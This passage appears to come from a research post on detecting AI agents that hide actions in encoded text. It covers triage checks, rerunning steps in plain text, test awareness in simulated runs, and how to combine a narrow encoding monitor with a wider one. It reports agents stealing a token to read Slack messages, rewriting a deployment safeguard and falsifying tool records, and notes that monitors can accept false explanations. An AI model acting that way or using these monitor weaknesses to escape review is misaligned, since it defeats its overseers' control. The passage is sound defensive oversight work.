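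3. Look for disclosure in the agent's messages and reasoning, and check that the decoded content matches it.
4. Rerun the step in plain text to see whether the tool or a filter would have stopped it. If it goes through without trouble, habit and concealment both remain possible.

In the worked example, the second check cuts 20,018 flags to 210, and the third picks out 8 of those. A person can read the 8 in under three hours. Reading the other 202 would take 67 hours and turn up four true cases, so it is worth the cost only if finding each case averts at least about $1,500 of harm. An overseer short of time could read a random sample of the 202, which would also help estimate how many true cases the checks missed.

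Rerunning comes last because someone has to rebuild the agent's environment. OpenAI's simulation with past coding tasks suggests that this is feasible but imperfect. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the original traffic. An agent that suspects a test might avoid an encoding it would use in real work, so a rerun without encoded text does not rule out concealment.

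### Encoding as one input to a wider monitor

A monitor that looks only for encoded text would miss most of what overseers worry about. OpenAI describes four of Astra's level 3 flags from the simulation, and none depended on encoded text. In one, the agent took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that allowed deployments only from a project's main branch. The falsified tool records in July were also in plain text.

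Encoding is more useful as a reason to look harder at a transcript that is already suspicious. A wider monitor with MALT's error rates for reward hacking has a likelihood ratio of about 17, and the hypothetical narrow monitor for unexplained encoding has one of 500. If concealment affects one transcript in 10,000, a flag from the wider monitor alone raises the probability of concealment to about 0.2%, and a flag from the narrow monitor alone raises it to about 5%. Both flags together would raise it to about 47% if they were independent. They probably are not, because the encoded string may also have triggered the wider monitor. Rerunning the wider monitor with the string masked would show how much its flag depends on other evidence.

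Combining the signs need not take much compute, since a program can do the decoding and the wider monitor can be fairly small. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* describes training Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to detect scheming better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small commercial models that relied on prompts alone.

A simple encoding detector whose flags the wider monitor cannot overrule may still be worth keeping. A language model may accept a false explanation, as the monitors in *SHADE-Arena* did, while a pattern matcher ignores explanations. To limit reviews, the overseer could send people a random sample of the flags the wider monitor dismisses, plus every dismissed flag whose decoded text contains a credential.
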